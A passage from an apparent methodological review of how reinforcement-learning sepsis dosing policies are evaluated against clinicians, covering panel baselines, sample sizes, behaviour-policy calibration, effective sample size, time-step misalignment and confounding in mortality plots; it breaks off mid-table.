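The human baseline must exclude each clinician's judgment of her own dose, because she always accepts it. If all three clinicians judged every dose, their average count score would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as the policy's. Their average density score would rise even more, from 0.0008 to 0.0053. The policy's density score of 0.0043 is about five times the correct baseline of 0.0008, but it would fall below the baseline if the clinicians' own curves counted. Most of the policy's score comes from A's narrow curve.

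Because zero counts depend on panel size, the policy must face the same two-person panels as the clinicians do.

The baseline also helps explain the recorded action's score. Panel members all see the same chart, but the bedside doctor saw the patient. If panel members accept 70% of one another's doses but only 58% of the recorded ones, the gap suggests that the bedside doctor had information the panel lacked or practised differently. If both rates are 58%, ordinary disagreement between clinicians is enough to explain the recorded action's score.

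Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, formalise the same comparison to test whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out each human in turn and check, case by case, whether the model or that human is closer to the remaining humans. They recommend at least three humans and 50 to 100 cases. The test includes an allowance in the model's favour because using the model is cheaper, and the suggested allowance is largest when the humans are experts. A dosing study should set this allowance to zero, because a lower cost doesn't justify worse doses.

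That test needs the same people to judge every case, which is difficult to arrange with busy consultants. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw several human answers for each case, replace one with the model's, and test whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. About 100 cases are often enough. They warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, so a panel split between clinicians who favour liberal fluid and those who favour restrictive fluid needs a separate test for each group.

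Data for a rough human baseline in sepsis already exist. Nagendran and colleagues published the doses that their 86 doctors chose, including those chosen without advice. They didn't collect uncertainty ranges, so nobody can calculate a count score from these data. But researchers could measure how often one doctor's unaided dose is within, say, 25 mL an hour of another's for the same patient.

### How many cases a study needs

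Li and colleagues acknowledged that a full validation would need more participants and wrote that they were building a larger dataset. No larger study with these scores appears to have followed, from their group or any other. The group's later studies had different aims. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician against four defined clinical hazards. For the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the researchers designed unsafe doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate and had an independent panel of intensive care doctors check them. Other groups still rarely use panels of clinicians. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists a series of studies on sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation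 as having "retrospective evaluation only".

The size of a new study depends mainly on how low a rate of unanimous rejection it has to rule out. If no unanimous rejection occurs in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for n above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. It also warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harmful events.

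| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no unanimous rejection | Cases needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A rate of 1% is still high for a system that recommends a dose every hour, because it means about one unanimously rejected dose in every two 48-hour stays. Planning for exactly 299 cases is risky, since a single rejection would leave the study too small to rule out a 1% rate.

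The cases must be independent, so the simplest design uses one decision from each patient. At the 80 seconds per case that Nagendran and colleagues recorded, one doctor would need nearly seven hours to judge 300 cases, without any questions about uncertainty. If 30 clinicians judged 30 cases each, every case would have a panel of three, and each clinician would need about 40 minutes, or perhaps two sessions with the extra questions. Mixing the panels so that the same three people rarely judge together would limit the influence of any one clinician. With the variances assumed earlier, the margin on the count score would shrink from ±0.17 to about ±0.05.

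### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. A dosing study needs the same details and several more:

- the clinicians' hospitals and any ties to the developers
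- the number of patients, decisions per patient and clinicians per decision, and how the developers chose the cases
- the exact questions about doses and uncertainty, what the chart showed, and any information that only the policy or only the panel had
- the dose units, any transformation of them, and the rule for counting a dose as acceptable
- the raw counts behind every score, for each drug and for both together, with hours on and off vasopressors shown separately
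- every unanimous rejection, with the patient it came from, whether the dose was too high or too low, and whether the panel accepted the recorded dose
- the same scores for the recorded action, for each left-out clinician, and for a simple rule such as repeating the previous hour's dose
- confidence intervals that allow for repeated patients and clinicians
- which of these choices the developers fixed before they saw any scores
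- each clinician's anonymised answers, so that others can recalculate the scores under a different rule

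## Using hospital records when there is no panel

Most developers never recruit a panel. They compare the policy with doses that clinicians have given, using a large database that holds hundreds of thousands of them. They fit a behaviour policy, which estimates how often clinicians choose each dose for patients in a given state, and then look up its estimate for the recommended dose. If clinicians set noradrenaline between 0.15 and 0.25 in 8% of the hours when patients were in a state like the 70 kg man's, the recommended 0.20 is uncommon but has precedents.

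That 8% is the nearest equivalent to the density score. The records have no equivalent of the count score, because nobody asked the doctors which other doses they would have tolerated. The 8% could mean that every doctor gives such a dose one time in twelve, or that one doctor in twelve always does, and developers can only find out if the records identify the prescriber. But these were real decisions by doctors who could see the patient, and there are far more of them than any panel could supply.

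### Estimating how often clinicians give a dose

The simplest behaviour policy is a table of counts. Developers group similar patients into clusters, such as the AI Clinician's 750 states. Within each cluster, they divide the number of times clinicians gave a particular dose by the number of recorded steps. If clinicians gave it in 14 of 200 steps, its estimated probability is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%.

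Many actions will have a count near zero in a given state. Figures from Komorowski and colleagues imply about 260 training steps per state, which would be about ten for each of the 25 actions if clinicians used them all equally often, but they don't. Smoothing removes the zeros by adding a small number to every count. If developers add one, a dose that nobody gave gets a probability of 0.4% in a state with 200 steps and 2.2% in a state with only 20. Smoothing therefore makes an untried dose look most plausible where there is least data.

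The clusters are partly arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy. They then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

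Nearest-neighbour methods don't need fixed clusters. For each patient, they find the k most similar recorded steps and take the share in which clinicians gave the dose. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) used 100 neighbours, so the smallest probability above zero was 1%. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) used a larger k, roughly 2,000 for four-hour steps in the training data, judging by its cohort sizes. A larger k gives steadier estimates, but the neighbours are less similar to the patient. A patient in an unusual condition may have only a few dozen close matches, and the other neighbours will be ordinary cases.

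The closest matches often include the patient's own adjacent hours, when the pump was probably running at the same rate. Developers should exclude those hours, or the recorded dose will look more common than it was among other patients.

A random forest learns which measurements matter for the decision. It builds many decision trees, each of which splits the recorded steps into small groups by questions such as whether the mean pressure is below 60. The patient falls into one group per tree, and the forest averages how often clinicians gave the dose in those groups. A neural network fits a smooth function from the measurements to a probability for every dose. It handles long histories well, but it will also produce a confident probability for a patient unlike anyone in the records. For exact doses rather than bands, any of these models has to produce a density, so the choice of units matters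 again.

### Checking that the probabilities are right

A behaviour policy is calibrated if its probabilities match how often clinicians gave each dose. Across all the steps where it assigns a 10% probability to a dose, clinicians should have given that dose about 10% of the time.

Developers often report the area under the ROC curve instead. This is the chance that the model gives a dose a higher probability at a step where clinicians chose it than at a step where they didn't. It measures ranking, so halving all of a dose's probabilities wouldn't change it. Sun and Tang considered calibration when they chose nearest neighbours, but they used this area to choose k. Their model scored about 0.95 with all actions pooled and between 0.77 and 0.81 with each action counted equally. The lower figures are more relevant here because rare doses count as much as common ones. Sun and Tang acknowledge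 that the field has no accepted standard for judging a behaviour policy.

Poor calibration is especially harmful in off-policy evaluation because the behaviour policy's probabilities are the denominators of the weights. If the model's probability for the recorded dose is 20% too low, that step's ratio is 25% too large. The same error at each of 18 steps would make the patient's weight about 56 times too large.

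Developers can check calibration by grouping the steps of patients not used for fitting by predicted probability and comparing each group with what clinicians did. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fitted, validated and calibrated its behaviour policy on one part of the data and kept the rest for evaluation. Checking patients on and off vasopressors separately is worthwhile because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the groups are combined. Low probabilities need the most careful checking because they determine whether a dose counts as rare.

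### Cut-offs for rare doses

Developers can also use the behaviour policy to restrict which doses a learned policy may recommend. They choose a cut-off, remove every dose that clinicians gave less often than that in the patient's state, and let the learned policy pick the best remaining dose. Smit and colleagues used such a cut-off in 2024. Sun and Tang applied theirs during training and tried eight values. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* allowed any dose with an estimated probability above zero, which with 100 neighbours means at least one similar patient had received it.

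The cut-off is a compromise, because a high one excludes almost everything except common practice and a low one admits doses whose estimated benefit is based on a few patients. It should be a proportion as well as a count, since five occurrences of a dose are 10% of the steps in a state with 50 steps but only 0.5% in a state with 1,000.

The AI Clinician's recommended action passed a 5% cut-off in 513 of its 750 states. Komorowski and colleagues describe this as "over 2/3 of the time", but it is a share of states, which need not contain equal numbers of patients. A more useful figure would be the share of all doses recommended for patients kept out of training that fall below the cut-off, which is the closest equivalent to a zero count available from the records.

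A 5% cut-off also depends on how finely the developers divide the doses. If they split a dose band in half, an action with a probability of 8% becomes two actions with about 4% each, and both fail. The cut-off applies to each step separately. If clinicians choose a dose 6% of the time, independently at each step, they give it three times in a row in about one of every 4,600 three-step sequences. A policy can therefore pass at every step and still recommend a course of treatment that no patient has had.

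### What the agreement measures ask

Published studies measure a policy's agreement with the records in several ways. Exact match is how often the policy chose the same dose as the clinician. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) compared a standard learning algorithm with a modified one on the usual grid of 25 actions. The standard policy matched clinicians 68.7% of the time and the modified one 64.2%. A match can also allow a tolerance. *researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions*, a summary of the 2018 AI Clinician study, reports that patients received a fluid dose within 10 mL an hour or 10% of the suggested dose about 36% of the time.

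No policy should be expected to match clinicians 100% of the time, because clinicians give different doses to patients in the same state. If they give their most common dose to 60% of the patients in a state, a policy that always recommends that dose matches 60% of the time, which is the highest match rate that can be expected. Developers should therefore report this ceiling next to the match rate.

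*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* uses normalised dose distance, which measures how far the policy's dose is from the clinician's. Unlike exact match, it gives credit for near misses, but it can make important differences look tiny.

If the policy outputs probabilities, developers can average the probabilities it gave to the actions clinicians took. For Wanjari's two policies, the averages were 0.574 and 0.568. This score doesn't need a behaviour policy, but it favours policies that concentrate on the most common dose, much as the integral version of the density score does.

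Total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare the policy's whole distribution of doses with the clinicians'. For two distributions p and q,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of doses. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no doses. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of p to q, weighted by p. It is also 0 for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and can change if p and q are swapped.

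Suppose clinicians treating patients in one state give noradrenaline at 0.10 in 60% of cases, 0.20 in 39% and 0.50 in 1%. A narrow policy gives these doses 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. A high-dose policy gives them 45%, 24% and 31%.

| Measure | Narrow policy | High-dose policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the policy's likeliest dose | 60% | 60% |
| Average probability of the clinician's dose | 0.58 | 0.37 |
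| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| KL(clinicians ‖ policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| KL(policy ‖ clinicians) | 0.23 | 0.82 |

The high-dose policy gives 0.50 to nearly a third of patients, a dose clinicians almost never give. Exact match, total variation and KL(clinicians ‖ policy) all fail to distinguish it from the narrow policy. The difference at 0.50 barely affects KL(clinicians ‖ policy) because that measure weights each dose by how often clinicians give it. KL(policy ‖ clinicians) weights each dose by how often the policy gives it, so it is better for finding recommendations that clinicians avoid. KL(clinicians ‖ policy) is better for finding common treatments that the policy has dropped.

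For a policy that always recommends a single dose, most of these measures depend only on b, the probability that clinicians give that dose, so reporting b is simplest. The expected match rate is b, total variation is 1 − b, and KL(policy ‖ clinicians) is −ln b. KL(clinicians ‖ policy) is infinite if clinicians ever give any other dose.

The choice of measure can also change which of two policies appears closer to practice. Wanjari's standard policy was closer to clinicians by exact match, but the modified policy was slightly closer by KL divergence (0.0052 against 0.0057).

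Wanjari also reports agreement over the last few steps of a stay, 75% for the standard policy and 86% for the modified one. High agreement here may not be the good sign Wanjari takes it to be, because doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient has moved to comfort care, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that historical records don't label these cases.

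In August 2026, Pérez-Roig and colleagues reported a total variation of 0.18 in a study of 36,872 stays. If a policy differs from clinicians by that much at every step, it can make the same choice as they do at most 82% of the time. If their choices are matched step by step, the policy and clinicians would agree throughout an 18-step stay only about 3% of the time. A policy can therefore be close to clinicians at each decision and still follow a course of treatment that few patients received.

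### How many patients the estimate rests on

Those few patients largely determine an off-policy estimate. The effective sample size measures how many patients are really contributing to it:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of patient i in the estimate. If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, it is about 4.

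Low agreement between the policy and clinicians shrinks the effective sample. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of another sepsis system, warns that weighted estimates vary widely for policies that differ from clinicians' decisions.

Gottesman and colleagues measured how severe this is for a policy that recommends one action per state. On average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had received the recommended action at every step. Those patients also had short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always recommends the clinicians' most common action, which is as close to practice as a one-action policy can get, matched only 167 patients.

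A small effective sample size can also make a policy look excellent. Sun and Tang scored policies on a scale where 100 means every patient survives. Among their candidates, the estimated value approached 100 as the effective sample size shrank. One policy scored 96.9, above the clinicians' 94.1, with an effective sample size of 2.2. Developers who choose by score alone will tend to select policies like this one, so Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing. They set it by hand because no standard minimum exists.

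The effective sample size depends on the behaviour policy as well as on the policy under test. Pérez-Roig and colleagues obtained 50.1 when they fitted the behaviour policy with a random forest and 4.0 with smoothed counts. Sun and Tang found that a neural network gave such low values that they reported results only with nearest neighbours. An estimate based on the equivalent of four patients is useless, but a higher number doesn't prove that the behaviour policy is right. If the policy under test is identical to the fitted behaviour policy, every ratio is 1 and the effective sample size equals the full sample size, however badly the behaviour policy fits the records. Reports of the effective sample size should therefore include a check of the behaviour policy's calibration.

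### Doses paired with later measurements

All of these calculations assume that each recorded dose was a response to the state it is paired with. Summarising a stay in four-hour steps can put measurements and doses in the wrong order.

Suppose the 70 kg man's mean pressure falls to 50 at one o'clock. A doctor raises noradrenaline to 0.30, and by three o'clock the pressure is 72. If developers combine the records from noon to four, they pair the highest dose, 0.30, with an average pressure that includes the recovery. A behaviour policy fitted to this data associates high doses of noradrenaline with reasonable pressures. A policy tested on the data also receives measurements taken after the dose, which it won't have at the bedside. These measurements may make the clinician's dose easier to predict and so inflate the policy's agreement with clinicians.

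*Off by a beat*, as summarised in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, found that this misalignment led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states and affected more than 80% of the existing literature. It corrects the problem by pairing the measurements from one step with the doses from the next. Sun and Tang arrange their data this way, and Pei and colleagues' system also sets doses for the next four hours.

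Shifting the doses prevents the policy from using measurements taken after a dose, but it can make the reason for a dose look like its result. In the example, the doses given between noon and four are now paired with the measurements from eight to noon, before the pressure fell. The fall to 50 that prompted the doctor to act appears in the following state, as if the higher dose had caused it.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measured how often grouping intensive care records into time steps reverses the apparent order of glucose measurements and insulin changes. The researchers took cases where a doctor or nurse changed the insulin rate after a glucose measurement, and grouped the records into steps of one to four hours. In more than 70% of these cases, grouping made the insulin change appear to come before the measurement, and longer steps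 reversed more of them. Averaging the glucose values within each step also hid episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

The same study tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse in the simulator than the decisions it had learned from. Off-policy evaluation on the grouped data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, while its predictions on the original, irregularly timed data were fairly accurate. The size of the effect may differ in sepsis, because the simulated decisions came at random times while real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. But regrouping data in time is common, and 43 of the 50 medical studies that the researchers reviewed had done it.

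Shorter steps reduce the problem but also lower the effective sample size, because they give the policy more chances to depart from the recorded doses. With steps of one, four and eight hours, Sun and Tang's main policies had effective sample sizes of about 48, 162 and 306, from roughly 2,760 test patients. Their policies trained on one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, but Sun and Tang measured performance with the same kind of off-policy estimate, so this result doesn't establish which step length would be best for patients.

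Developers who only want to check agreement don't need fixed time steps. They can take each moment when someone changed a pump's rate and use only the measurements available before it. They also need moments when someone reviewed the patient and left the rate alone, or the behaviour policy will overestimate how often clinicians change it. Those moments are harder to find because records seldom show that a doctor looked at the monitor and decided to wait.

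### The U-shaped mortality plot

Many researchers go beyond measuring agreement and use the records to argue that a policy is better than the clinicians. For each patient or step, they subtract the recommended dose from the recorded one, group the results by difference, and plot the share of patients who died in each group. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero. The researchers then argue that the policy's dose must be the right one because patients survived most often when doctors happened to give it.

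*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) plotted mortality against the difference between the clinician's dose and the policy's, and took the low point at zero as "indicating the validity of the learned policy". The 2018 AI Clinician study also reported the lowest mortality among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) and *medDreamer* (2025) state that a good policy should produce a curve of this shape.

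Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's authors, had already tested the argument in May 2018. They drew the plot for a learned policy and found the expected U shape. Then they drew it for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never gives either drug. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

This happens because sicker patients receive higher doses and are more likely to die. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, noradrenaline makes no difference to survival. Of these, 700 are mildly ill and receive none, and 5% of them die. Another 200 are moderately ill and receive 0.10, and 20% die. The remaining 100 are severely ill and receive 0.40, and 50% die. A policy that never gives noradrenaline matches the dose given to the first group, but differs by 0.10 from the second and 0.40 from the third.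 Mortality therefore rises with distance from the policy's dose, so the policy appears to save lives even though the dose has no effect on survival.

This explains the side of the U where patients received more than the policy recommended. The other side can arise in a similar way. A policy trained on doctors' decisions may recommend its highest doses mainly for very sick patients, so patients who received much less than it recommended would mostly be very sick too.

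The way researchers group doses makes the curves even more alike. Gottesman and colleagues used one level for no drug and four levels with equal numbers of recorded doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level but the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. When a policy recommends any level below the top, the difference between the recommended and recorded doses is therefore almost the same as the recorded dose. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such plots.

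### Adjusting for how ill the patients were

The obvious repair is to compare patients who were equally ill. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, measured the distance between the policy's and the clinicians' doses at each step, combined both drugs and averaged over the stay. They then fitted a regression:

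outcome = β₀ + β₁ × distance + adjustments for the patient's condition

Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, organ failure and other illnesses, lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. For deaths, they used the logistic version, which models the odds. Their β₁ was 0.48, so each standard deviation of extra distance from the policy was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of dying in hospital. Policies trained on simpler rewards had almost the same coefficient, about 0.50. A random policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations, which they take as evidence that the results don't come from variation in doses alone.

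The adjusted regression is better than a raw plot, but severity can still explain much of the result because the adjustments cover only the patient's condition at the start. If he deteriorates on the second day, his doses and his risk of dying both rise, and the regression attributes part of that risk to his distance from the policy.

The random policy is also a weak control. If distance is measured in dose levels from 0 to 4, a patient who gets neither drug is on average exactly as far from a random policy as one who gets the top level of both. The mildest and most severe cases therefore have the same average distance, so any link between distance and severity largely disappears. A policy of never treating would be a much harder test, because distance from it is the amount of treatment the patient received. If that policy also had a β₁ near 0.5, we could conclude little about the learned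 policy from the result.

One of the outcomes, the amount of treatment given, is close to circular. Patients whose care was further from the policy received more fluid and vasopressor, and Tan and colleagues infer that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. But if a policy tends to recommend low doses, the patients furthest from it will almost inevitably be those who received high ones. Tan and colleagues call their results associations and "evidence of clinical alignment rather than policy optimality".

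*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* shows that the association between mortality and how closely care matches a policy can reverse with the choice of policy. The researchers trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths. Both agreed closely with clinicians on average. Patients whose care was closer to the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (correlation 0.119), while those whose care was closer to the joint policy were less likely to die (correlation −0.316).

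The researchers traced the difference to patients with several other illnesses. The pain-only policy tended to recommend the kind of dosing that these patients already received, while the joint policy departed from it. Such patients die more often anyway, so agreement with the pain-only policy is partly a sign of frailty. The joint policy had also learned, from other patients in the same database, which doses were associated with survival. The same pattern in the test patients confirms that the association is stable, but not that the doses caused survival. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the limitations they list include confounding by indication, in which the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome.

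Anyone who publishes a mortality plot or regression should repeat the analysis for a policy that never treats, one that chooses doses at random and one that repeats the previous dose. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which random policies beat the learned ones under some evaluation methods and reward designs.

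## Where agreement with clinicians misleads about safety

A safety check based on agreement with clinicians can pass a dose that would harm the patient or reject one that would help. The risk of either error is greatest in difficult cases, where clinicians agree least with one another.

### How far clinicians differ

Sivaraman and colleagues tested a sepsis system first on hospital records and then with doctors. For each four-hour period, the system finds the 100 most similar periods in past patients' records and groups them into 12 broad treatments. Each treatment combines one of four fluid choices, including a diuretic to remove fluid, with one of three vasopressor choices. The system recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among those patients.

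On 6,928 patients not used in training, the system matched the doctors' fluid choice 67.6% of the time and their vasopressor choice 90.5% of the time. Off-policy evaluation estimated its value at 2.97 points above the doctors', on a scale where survival earns 15 points and death loses 15. A developer who checked only these results would see a policy that agrees with clinicians and appears to outperform them.

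The researchers went on to examine four overlapping groups of complex patients.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Fluid match | Vasopressor match | Value minus doctors' value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 67.6% | 90.5% | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Severe organ failure | 26.3% | 67.1% | 83.6% | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 21.1% | 64.0% | 84.1% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
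| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.8% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Many plausible treatments | 15.9% | 58.6% | 74.6% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |

The intervals for all four complex groups include zero, so we can't conclude from the records that the system is worse than doctors in any of them. But its performance relative to doctors was significantly worse in patients with widespread abnormal results than in other patients, and the same was true where the plausible treatments differed widely. The match rates give little sign of this. The system matched doctors' vasopressor choices about 84% of the time both in patients with severe organ failure, where its estimated value was above the doctors', and in patients with widespread abnormal results, where it was below.

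In the second half of the study, 228 American critical care physicians treated the six difficult cases that the expert panel had rated. Their unaided choices got the panel's top rating only 47.1% of the time and varied widely. Between them, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 of the 14 to 16 options for each patient.

A doctor who always followed the system's single recommendation would have made a top-rated choice 31.8% of the time. The system makes one such recommendation per case, so it matched a top-rated choice in about two of the six cases, and another six might give a very different figure. The ratings came from five experts and don't measure whether a choice improves survival. In at least one case the highest rating was only 5 out of 7.

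Doctors who saw a single recommendation made a top-rated choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw treatments to avoid. None of the three groups differed clearly from doctors without advice. Doctors' acceptance of advice was also a poor guide to its quality. Those who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, doctors chose the treatments it warned against 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%.

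When doctors corrected a poor recommendation, they mostly changed it by one step, for example by keeping its fluid choice and changing the vasopressor. A developer who counts near misses as agreement would therefore give the system credit for recommendations that doctors had to correct.

Wide disagreement among clinicians also weakens the count score. Suppose three clinicians each accept any fluid rate within 50 mL an hour of the one they would choose. In a straightforward case they would choose 90, 100 and 110 mL an hour, and in a difficult one 0, 150 and 300. The table shows the scores of a policy that picks a rate at random between 0 and 350 mL an hour.

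| | Straightforward case | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy: zero count | 66% | 29% |
| Random policy: average count score | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Human baseline | 1 | 0 |

The random policy scores poorly in the straightforward case. In the difficult case, its zero count is less than half as high, and it beats the human baseline because no clinician accepts another's dose. The range of doses that at least one clinician would accept is therefore widest where a safety test matters most. Real clinicians would probably also each give a wider range in a difficult case, which would lower the zero count further.

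Doctors can disagree about how ill a patient is before they even consider a dose. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow. Each consultant rated the same 60 sets of patient data from A, relatively stable, to E, severe cardiovascular instability. They saw six values for each patient: two drug doses, mean arterial pressure, heart rate and two measures of oxygen. Their agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

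κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two raters give the same patient the same rating. Chance agreement is how often they would do so if they rated at random, using each letter as often as the whole group did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 25%, a kappa of 0.383 would mean that two consultants gave the same rating about 54% of the time.

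Some of the disagreement seems to come from consultants consistently applying different rules, rather than from carelessness. One consultant rated 3.3% of the patients C, the middle category, and another rated 36.7% C. Models trained on each of these two consultants' ratings could reproduce them fairly well, which suggests that each consultant was applying consistent rules. Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants didn't produce a better standard. A model trained on those majority ratings correctly classified about 25% of patients at another hospital who were about to die or leave intensive care, compared with 44% for a model trained only on the more consistent consultants' majority ratings.

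These consultants rated severity and did not choose doses, so 0.383 is not an estimate of how well doctors agree on noradrenaline doses. But doctors who disagree about how ill a patient is will probably also disagree about how to treat the patient.

Kappa also helps in judging the 90.5% match on vasopressors. Suppose the system and the doctors each chose no vasopressor in 90% of periods, one in 9% and several in 1%. They would match 82% of the time by chance, and a 90.5% match would give a kappa of only 0.48.

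### Unsafe doses that score well

Doctors on a panel may all accept the same harmful dose because they share a habit or follow the same rule. American hospitals report their performance on SEP-1, a government quality measure for sepsis that includes giving 30 mL of fluid per kilogram to patients with low blood pressure or high lactate. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the criticism that the measure encourages doctors to give the full volume even to patients whose hearts and lungs may not cope with it. If three American doctors all accept that volume, their votes may partly reflect the measure rather than three separate judgements about the patient. Recruiting more doctors who work under the same measure would narrow the score's confidence interval without making the dose safer.

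It is unclear whether the standard volume is a mistake, and a panel's unanimous agreement can't settle the question. Nguyen and colleagues describe an African trial in which aggressive fluid treatment worsened breathing and raised mortality, but warn that the hospitals had far fewer resources than a typical intensive care unit. In better-equipped hospitals, trials that compared restrictive with liberal fluid after the initial treatment found no difference in deaths.

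A dose can also score well because the policy's state omits something the bedside doctors knew. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) advises doctors to identify unstable shock by physical examination, and lists mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs. A policy that receives only vital signs and laboratory results lacks this information.

Suppose a dosing policy has identical data for 100 patients. Doctors gave 80 of them noradrenaline at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and gave 0.25 to the other 20, whose skin was mottled. If the policy recommends 0.05 for everyone, it matches the doctors 80% of the time, the highest rate any single dose could achieve. But the 20 sickest patients would each get a fifth of the dose their doctors thought necessary.

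Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this kind of mixing in MIMIC-III. When they grouped patients by raw measurements and past treatment, patients with and without septic shock often ended up in the same state, although doctors had given them quite different vasopressor doses. A policy trained on such states tends to recommend too little treatment, because the patients who received little were healthier and more often survived. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by building the states from combinations of measurements that tracked treatment and outcome, but this works only for information that is in the record.

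A panel given only the policy's inputs will also miss this error, but a second round with a fuller chart could catch it. Sivaraman and colleagues' written cases included physical examinations and scan results from the discharge notes, which their system had never received. If clinicians accept a dose based on the numbers alone but reject it after reading the notes, the notes contain information that the policy needs.

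Small excesses of fluid that a panel accepts hour by hour can also add up, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients develop fluid overload. If a policy recommended 50 mL an hour more than the doctors gave, a patient treated under it would have received an extra two litres after 40 hours. The panel would not see that excess, because the chart for hour 40 shows the fluid the doctors gave. Scoring recorded hours one by one therefore never tests the policy on a patient who has received its earlier doses.

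Showing the panel the policy's running total of fluid would only partly help, because developers can't show how his lungs and blood pressure would have responded to fluid that nobody gave him. An extra two litres may be harmless for most patients, since a restrictive strategy in one large intensive care trial reduced total fluid without reducing deaths. It would be more worrying in a man with heart failure.

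### Treatment withdrawal copied from the records

Doctors often withdraw vasopressors from dying patients, so the records contain very ill patients whose doses are falling. A policy trained to imitate doctors could learn to lower doses as patients get sicker, and this would make it match the records closely.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented at a medical informatics symposium in November 2026, looked for this behaviour in two policies trained on MIMIC-III. The first was trained to copy the doctors' doses, and its inputs included each patient's earlier doses. The second did not have earlier doses as an input, and its training combined imitation with an estimate of which doses led to better outcomes. The copying policy scored better on the usual measures, with a lower average squared error against the doctors' doses (0.0098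 against 0.0742) and a slightly higher estimated value (65.29 against 63.43).

The researchers then ran what they call a counterfactual clinical audit. They changed selected values in patients' charts, left everything else as recorded, and checked whether the recommended doses moved in the direction that sepsis guidelines imply.

| Change to the chart | Expected response | Copying policy | Policy without earlier doses |
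|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to creatinine, a measure of kidney function | Little change | Average change of 0.060 | Average change of 0.032 |
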